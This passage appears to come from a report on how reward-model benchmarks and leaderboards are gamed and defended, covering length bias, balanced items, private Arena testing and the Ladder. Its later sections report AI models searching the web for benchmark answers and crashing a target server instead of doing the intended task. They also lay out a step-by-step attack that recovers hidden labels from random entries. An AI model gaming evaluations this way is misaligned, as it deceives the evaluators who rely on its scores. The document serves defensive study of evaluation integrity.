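The method might work just by penalising long answers. To check this, Wang and colleagues trained another model with weights based only on the difference in length, at a strength matched to their own method. In a single run, the Hard score rose by 30.0 points, to 72.0, but the Easy score fell by 41.3 points, to 46.3, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. In the same run, their own method raised the Hard score by 12.2 points and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 1.5.

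The length-only model ranks first by a wide margin on Hard scores alone, but last on the full average, at 61.7 compared with 65.7 for the researchers' method and 66.5 for ordinary training. The researchers did not tune the strength of the length correction, so a milder version might have worked better.

#### Debiasing or a new proxy

Their method therefore does more than penalise length, and in chat it looks like real debiasing. But the target came from RM-Bench, which was also the main test. The finer target raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points and lowered RewardBench 2 by 4.3, as one would expect if training had partly fitted RM-Bench's own features. RewardBench 2 was not a fully independent check, since the researchers consulted it when they chose their targets. That should have favoured a good result there, which makes the drop stronger evidence of fitting to RM-Bench.

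### How RewardBench 2 differs from the original

RM-Bench balances two known cues. When Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, they changed several parts of the benchmark's construction, and each change makes different exploits harder.

About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed into a chatbot. The team compared its prompts with 20 widely used benchmarks and found no overlap, so a judge could not have been trained on them through those benchmarks. However, anyone can train on the prompts now that they are public.

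The answers come from 20 models and some human writers. The team found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, so a benchmark with few authors could give some judges an unfair advantage. A varied pool also makes it harder to score well by recognising one strong author. In Precise IF, the domain on following exact instructions, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. This is the only domain where Ravuru and Srivastava's search found no surface cues.

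Offering four answers instead of two lowers the guessing rate from 50% to 25%, which leaves more room between guessing and a strong judge, but a surface cue can still beat guessing. Suppose a cue picks the right answer in 70% of pairs, and its strength is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers. It would then pick the right answer from four about 47% of the time, which is 22 points above guessing, compared with 20 points for pairs.

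Ties are questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a judge gives "red" 5.0, "blue" 4.0 and "brown" 3.5. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the right answers differ by 1.0 and the gap to the wrong one is only 0.5. A judge with a strong preference for longer or more common words would therefore lose points even if it never put a wrong answer first.

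Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The new format alone could explain much of the drop, because under the same bell-curve assumption, a judge that is right on 90% of pairs would pick the best of four responses about 78% of the time.

Some evidence also suggests that developers had fitted their models to the first version. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and found that scores on the two benchmarks were more closely related for these than for other developers' models. They describe this as a sign of potential "metric capture". This evidence is only indirect, because the other developers' models differ from theirs in many other ways.

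#### Fewer options for TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Simple heuristics could beat its multiple-choice version, so in January 2025 its creators announced a new one on LessWrong, with one true and one false option for each question. When a question has several wrong options, they can resemble one another and make the right one stand out. Having only one wrong option prevents this. But the two options can still differ in length or wording, so the number of options matters less than whether the right answers share such a feature across questions.

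### Scoring over rewrites

A benchmark can also present the same item in several forms and give credit only for consistent answers. reWordBench (2025) applies changes such as typos and paraphrases to items from RewardBench and tests whether reward models are robust to them.

Requiring a correct answer on every rewrite of an item lowers a shortcut's score only if the rewrites change the cue it relies on. The length rule for RewardBench scores 71.6%. If its success on each of four rewrites were independent, it would get all four right only 26% of the time. But if the longer answer stays longer in every version, the rule will be right on all four or wrong on all four, and it will still score 71.6%.

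RM-Bench has nine pairings for each prompt. If a judge had to get all nine right to earn credit, a rule that always prefers one style would score zero, because it fails one of every two pairings that swap the styles of the better and worse responses. Random guessing would succeed on one prompt in 512. But good judges would lose points too. A judge that was right on 95% of pairings, with independent errors, would get all nine right only 63% of the time, and a single wrong label would invalidate the whole item.

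Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, apply this kind of scoring to models that answer questions. Their 544 easy prompts form 136 families of four, made by changing names, the order of clauses or details of a picture. A model answers each prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, its consistency on that prompt is the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right:

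consistency = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A model with five right answers out of six gets 5/15, or 33%. The family score multiplies the four results, so one unreliable prompt lowers the score for the whole family. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but averaged 85.8% on families.

Some of these changes alter the answer, so the score combines stability under rewording with success on closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues also kept only variants that at least one of seven models had failed, which makes the families harder than ordinary rewrites would be.

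*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) keeps the answers fixed and changes the prompt. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers in different styles and four prompts, each with a different best answer. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation for a workshop with teenagers. A judge that always prefers the same style will pick the same answer every time and be right for one prompt in four. Knowing that the question is about safety does not help, since all four prompts are about safety. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49.3% of the time.

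Each prompt also has two paraphrases, and a separate consistency score measures how often a judge ranks the answers identically under all three wordings. The right answer depends partly on style, so the benchmark tests whether a judge follows the user's wishes, not whether it can ignore style.

### The costs of balanced items

Balancing surface cues requires answers that no model would normally write. RM-Bench's concise answers average 40 tokens in chat and 25 in safety, and some are paired with answers more than ten times as long. An answer this short may also leave out something a user would want. Many of the RM-Bench items whose labels Land and Bikel questioned pair a concise answer with a detailed one, and a judge that prefers the detailed answer despite a small error may be right.

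Deliberate errors can be unnatural too. When Malik and colleagues built the factuality part of RewardBench 2, they found that reward models had more trouble with mistakes that language models made on their own than with mistakes made on instruction. Natural errors alone would have produced too few items, so more than half of the items use deliberate ones. A judge might earn points on those items by recognising what a deliberate error looks like.

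Builders can balance only the cues they know about. RM-Bench's style variants, for example, don't balance hedging, apologies or favourite phrases. Using one author for both answers protects against more cues, because it removes many differences that nobody has listed. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes one such difference in the original RewardBench, where the chosen mathematics answers often put the final result in a box and the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". Two answers sampled from the same model are much less likely to differ in this way.

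A balanced test also has a different mix of cases from ordinary use. According to figures that Wang and colleagues cite, the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in public preference datasets. If part of that preference reflects useful detail, a judge that treats length as weak evidence of quality could do better with real users and worse on RM-Bench's Hard split.

So far, the unnatural mix does not seem to have made RM-Bench less useful than RewardBench. Liu and colleagues trained language models with four reward models and compared the results with the reward models' benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, but with so few reward models, neither figure is statistically significant. The evidence that benchmark scores track downstream performance is stronger for RewardBench 2, at least when reward models are used to choose the best of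 several candidate answers.

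## Access, submission and reporting rules that raise the cost of gaming

Balanced test items protect only against the cues their builders thought of. The people who run a benchmark can also set rules on who sees the test data, how much each score reveals and what developers must disclose. In the effort model, these rules mostly make cues harder to find. They also take something away from honest developers, so each rule's effect on gaming has to be weighed against that loss.

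### Secret test data

Developers could have trained directly on most of the benchmarks that Skywork's V2 models topped, because the prompts, answers and labels were public. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang proposes keeping the data for some reward model benchmarks closed, as Scale AI does for its SEAL leaderboard. Models can also look up public answers during a test. Scale AI caught models searching the web for benchmark answers, according to NIST's *Background*, part of the US standards institute's guidance on cheating in AI evaluations. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many of these benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

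Secrecy stops memorisation and look-ups, but developers who know how the builders made the items can still learn the shortcuts from similar items of their own. It also means that only the benchmark's owner can check the items for flaws. Vu and colleagues found RewardBench's length biases, and Land and Bikel found its doubtful labels, because they could read the items. As a compromise, NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest. Outsiders can then check the subset for wrong labels and biases. Gamers can study it too, so the builders should search it for cues before they release it.

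Who holds the secret data also matters. In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, data owners supply unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores (NIST, 2026). The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AITE FAQ*, the first tests cover quantum dots, genomics and video, and language tasks are planned for later. AITE therefore has no test for judges of text yet.

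Closed models also make it hard to keep test prompts secret. Their developers don't want to hand over the weights, but a tester who sends prompts to a developer's servers reveals them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that runs tests in cryptographically secure environments, and presents it as a way to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. In principle, such an environment can keep the prompts from the developer and the weights from the tester.

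### What a single entry can reveal

Even if the data stay secret, the scores reveal some information about them. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE), by Frick, Li and colleagues, tested judges on human votes from the Arena and on answers that a program can check. One of the judges, NaiveVerbosityModel, which judges answers by length alone, agreed with human voters on difficult prompts 60% of the time, compared with 59% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The table shows NaiveVerbosityModel's accuracy on the checkable answers.

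| Domain | Longer answer preferred | The reverse rule, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 52% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 50% | 50% |
| Science (GPQA) | 48% | 52% |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 31% | 69% |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 52% | 48% |

This one entry shows that someone gaming the benchmark should pick the longer answer when people vote and the shorter one when the task is code. Picking the shorter program would beat all but one of the 15 real judges that Frick and colleagues list for code. PPE's data are public, so the entry revealed nothing new, but it would have revealed the same biases on a secret test that published its category scores.

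Publishing only the overall score gives limited protection against gaming. On RewardBench, a rule that always picks the longer response scores 42.9 overall, and a developer cannot tell from that total that Chat is the exception. But if a second entry reverses the rule in Chat alone, the change in the total reveals Chat's bias. Someone who knows the weights of the five categories can work out all the biases with only five entries. Hiding the category scores would therefore raise the number of entries needed from one to five, but every honest developer would lose the information about where a judge fails. Hiding them seems worthwhile only if entries are scarce.

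### Recovering hidden labels from random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that works even when a benchmark has no label bias. They had in mind competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants predict hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. For a benchmark of preference pairs, the attack has three steps:

1. Submit many entries that pick an answer at random in every pair.
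2. Discard the entries that score below 50%.
3. For each pair, pick the answer that most of the remaining entries picked.

A slightly stronger version flips every choice in the bad entries instead of discarding them, so an entry that is right 49% of the time becomes right 51% of the time.

To see why this works, suppose the test has n pairs. A random entry gets n/2 of them right on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. After the flipping, every entry gets at least half the pairs right, and the average entry exceeds half by about 0.4√n pairs. On RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, that is 22 pairs, so the average entry now gets 50.7% right.

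Now let k such entries vote on one pair. The right answer leads by 0.8k/√n votes on average, and the standard deviation of the lead is about √k. Dividing the first by the second gives

accuracy ≈ Φ(0.8 × √(k/n))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. With 300 entries and 2,985 pairs, x is 0.25 and the accuracy is 60%. Discarding the bad entries leaves only half as many voters and gives 57%.

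Category scores make the attack much stronger because the gamer can flip each entry separately in each category. This amounts to attacking five small tests at once with the same entries. The table shows the formula's results for RewardBench.

| Random entries | Only the overall score is public | All five category scores are public |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 64% |
| 300 | 60% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 86% |

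The middle column counts every pair equally. RewardBench's own weights would raise it by two points at most.

The resulting judge would score 50% on new pairs, no better than chance. The attack also needs far more entries than a category rule. Using only overall scores, it needs about 1,500 entries to match the 71.6 points that the length rule can earn after five.

Keeping the prompts secret as well as the labels does not stop the attack, because a submitted program can compute a random-looking choice from the text of each answer and repeat that choice in the final entry. Rounding the scores, as Kaggle did to five decimal places, also does little. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works when scores are accurate only to within 1/√n, which is 1.8 percentage points for RewardBench.

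Limiting the number of entries helps. At one entry a week, 300 entries would take almost six years. Honest developers would also have to wait a week for each result, although they can do most of their tuning on their own data.

Another defence is to base the final ranking only on examples for which contestants never received a score, as *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends. Kaggle keeps a second set of labels for this purpose. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, Blum and Hardt used 4,000 for the public score. The attack's final entry did much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. This defence suits a competition with a closing date, but a permanent leaderboard would need a steady supply of new examples.

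### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own solution lets people submit as often as they like but tells them less. They call it the Ladder. For each team, it works as follows:

1. Choose a step size η (eta), such as one percentage point.
2. Score each new entry without showing the result.
3. If the entry beats the team's best published score by more than η, publish its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
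4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

The gamer now learns only from random entries that set a new record. A series of 300 produces about six of these on average without the step size, and fewer with it.

The guarantee concerns the gap between a team's published score and the true accuracy of its best entry, meaning its accuracy on unlimited new items of the same kind. With suitable η, the gap is very likely to stay below a constant times

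(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Under Kaggle's ordinary system, the random-guess attack can open a gap that grows with √(k/n). Going from 300 entries to 30,000 multiplies that gap by ten but raises the Ladder's limit by only about 10%. The proven limit is weak for a test as small as RewardBench, however, because with 300 entries the expression above is already about 0.17, or 17 points, before multiplying by the constant. Blum and Hardt's simulation is more encouraging, since the attack gained no more against the Ladder than the luckiest random entry would have.

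The Ladder can provide such a guarantee only because it tracks one number per team, and finding the best entry is easier than keeping every score valid. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that, under standard assumptions about what computers can do efficiently, no practical method can keep every score valid after more than about n² entries, each chosen in light of earlier results.

Organisers may not know what step size to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares each new entry with the previous best, item by item, and publishes the new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. For example, if exactly one of the two judges is right on 10% of RewardBench's pairs, the new judge has to gain about 0.6 percentage points for its score to be published.

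Honest participants lose little under the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid entries from 200 teams, only a few places in the top ten changed. The small improvements that the Ladder does not report are often noise. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Blum and Hardt could distinguish the top entry from only two of the next nine.

A team with several accounts can get around the limit on information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Organisers therefore have to check identities or make the test much larger.

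The Ladder protects against overfitting to chance patterns in a particular set of items, but it would not stop a category rule that exploits label biases. Suppose a gamer first submits "always shorter" on RewardBench and scores 57.1, then reverses the rule for Chat and scores 71.6. The Ladder would publish the second score because the improvement is large. That score would even be accurate in the sense Blum and Hardt intended, since the rule would do as well on new pairs made in the same way.

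### Private testing on the Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from the Arena. It found that some developers could test several unreleased variants under false names and publish only the best score, which gave them more chances than other developers to score well. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March.

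In early April, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they found it no better than lower-ranked models, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report on the study. The ranked version was customised for human preference and was not available to users.

#### How much private testing gains

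Luck is one reason the best of many variants can score higher. Suppose a developer tests 27 copies of the same model and each receives 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The standard error of each rating would be about 11 points, so the luckiest copy would score about 22 points too high on average. A 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes.

Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena, which operates the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such results depend on how widely the simulated ratings vary, and that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about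 14 points for that case, so LMArena's estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good.

In an experiment the researchers also ran on the live site, two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlap. A 17-point difference is about what chance would produce, but it is still enough to move a model several places.

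The second source of gain is real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, and a gap that large is less likely to be due to chance. LMArena considers such selection useful because it helps developers find the model people like best, and The Decoder quotes its view that optimising for millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". That is reasonable if the preferences concern quality. If one variant wins because voters like a cheerful tone or long answers, private testing is a way to discover voters' biases, much as the length-only entry reveals the biases of a benchmark.

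New votes reduce the part of a variant's lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from fitting voters' tastes better. If luck puts the winning variant 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, pooling these with 3,000 new votes reduces the error to 5.5 points.

#### Who gets the data

Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's test data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. To measure how much such data help, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when the mixture contained 70%, but it improved little on other tasks.

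LMArena objected that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with human voters. That is correct, but a gain on Arena-like prompts without much gain elsewhere is still a sign of a learned shortcut. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI.

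#### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. The Arena has done neither. According to the Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test multiple variants, as the site's capacity allows, and receive the results privately.

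The Arena now also requires developers who want a leaderboard score before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, the Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule directly addresses the Llama 4 case and requires almost no extra work from an honest developer.

LMArena now treats the score of any model that was tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. In 2025 it had planned to do this only for developers who tested more than ten models in parallel. The new votes remove most of the luck from the score, so the rule partly serves the same purpose as a cap on how many models a developer can test.

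Developers have also lost one way to tailor a public model to voters. In April 2026, Arena still let them choose the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The newer rules omit that permission.

Publishing every private score would expose selection better, but it would also reveal unreleased work, and some developers might stop testing early. A cap on variants would not burden small developers, since they rarely have many. It would limit how much a large developer can learn about voters' tastes, which fresh votes and written confirmation cannot do.

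### Testing judges on the work they will do

A benchmark can also check whether a judge is useful. The method that takes less computing is to have the judge choose among answers. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills. They then graded the answer that each of 113 reward models rated highest. These results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores.

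This check is harder to game with length alone. When Frick and colleagues used 14 reward models to choose among many answers to the same prompt, the length-only entry came last, averaging 47% right compared with 65% for the best model. The language model needs to write the answers only once, so testing each additional judge takes little extra compute. But once the answers are public, they become another fixed test set that developers can fit their judges to.

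The more compute-intensive way is to train a language model with each judge. Malik and colleagues did this with 17 reward models and PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to about 60, while very weak ones tended to give worse results. Because lineage matters so much in RLHF, a standard training test would favour judges related to the model being trained.

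Frick and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then used nine reward models to select the answers for training it. They put the trained models on the Arena and collected 12,190 human votes.

| Reward model used in training | Arena rating |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1,216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1,209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1,204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1,200 |
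| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1,189 |
| *No further training* | *1,178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1,176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1,173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1,173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1,172 |

Nemotron, which led RewardBench in July 2024, came last. The margins of error are about 10 points, so the bottom four probably neither helped nor hurt the model much.

Frick and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings best when they used its weakest categories instead of its average. The correlation was then 0.80, but with nine reward models the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any domain where its judge is weak. Leaderboards could therefore report each judge's lowest category score. This would not penalise the length rule on RewardBench, however, because the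 rule's lowest section score is 58.1, well above GPT-3.5-turbo's 44.5.

Tests that use a judge to train a language model are harder to game because a shortcut changes the model's behaviour, which other tests can then measure. The results still depend on who evaluates the trained model. If voters like long answers, a judge that rewards length may produce a model that wins votes. When Frick and colleagues used style-controlled ratings, accuracy on human preferences predicted the ratings slightly less well, while accuracy on checkable answers predicted them as well as before.

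Zhilin Wang considers a standard training test as a remedy for gaming, but the main obstacle is that the test is, in Wang's words, "very resource-intense". A leaderboard could reserve it for the few judges at the top, where a wrong ranking matters most.

### Disclosure and audits

The remaining rules concern what developers reveal about their submissions. RewardBench's maintainers flagged models whose training data overlapped with the test. Zhilin Wang thinks this gives developers a reason to hide their data, because outsiders can find an overlap only if the data is published. He compares the problem to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which sellers of good cars drop out because buyers can't tell which cars are good. Open developers may likewise give up if they keep losing to rivals whose methods nobody can inspect.

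He proposes labelling every entry as open-source (data and training method published), open-weight (only the model published) or closed. The labels would show readers which scores outsiders can investigate, without burdening developers or accusing anyone. They would not deter a developer who cares only about rank.

A leaderboard also needs a definition of cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model broke a stated rule or understood what the evaluator wanted. They wrote it with AI agents in mind, but it would also cover a judge that gets its points by relying on answer length, even if it learned to do so in ordinary training. An organiser could therefore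 correct a score without proving that anyone intended to cheat.

NIST's center searched its records of past tests with an AI tool and found successful cheating in at least 4.8% of runs on one cybersecurity benchmark. On two other benchmarks, each kind of cheating it found occurred in at most 0.3% of runs. In the cybersecurity case, models had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended security flaw, so the center rewrote its instructions to count such attempts as failures. NIST also recommends publishing the records of each run, or at least the test settings and the method of review. After users discovered that agents could find future fixes in the code history of SWE-bench Verified, they used public records to check how far this had affected the leaderboard.

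These practices are voluntary. The center also drafted a broader guide to automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until March 31, 2026.

For a reward model, the equivalent record is the list of scores it gave to each answer. Publishing that list takes almost no effort and makes a category rule easy to spot. On RewardBench, the length rule picks the wrong answer in about 900 pairs and the right one in the other 2,085. A judge that followed the rule would get all of the first group wrong and all of the second group right, while a judge that ignored length would do about equally well on both if the pairs were equally difficult. Organisers could report accuracy on each group for every category, which would also expose a judge that uses length only for mathematics or code. They would have to repeat the comparison for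 every other cue they know about, and a gamer could still use one they had missed.
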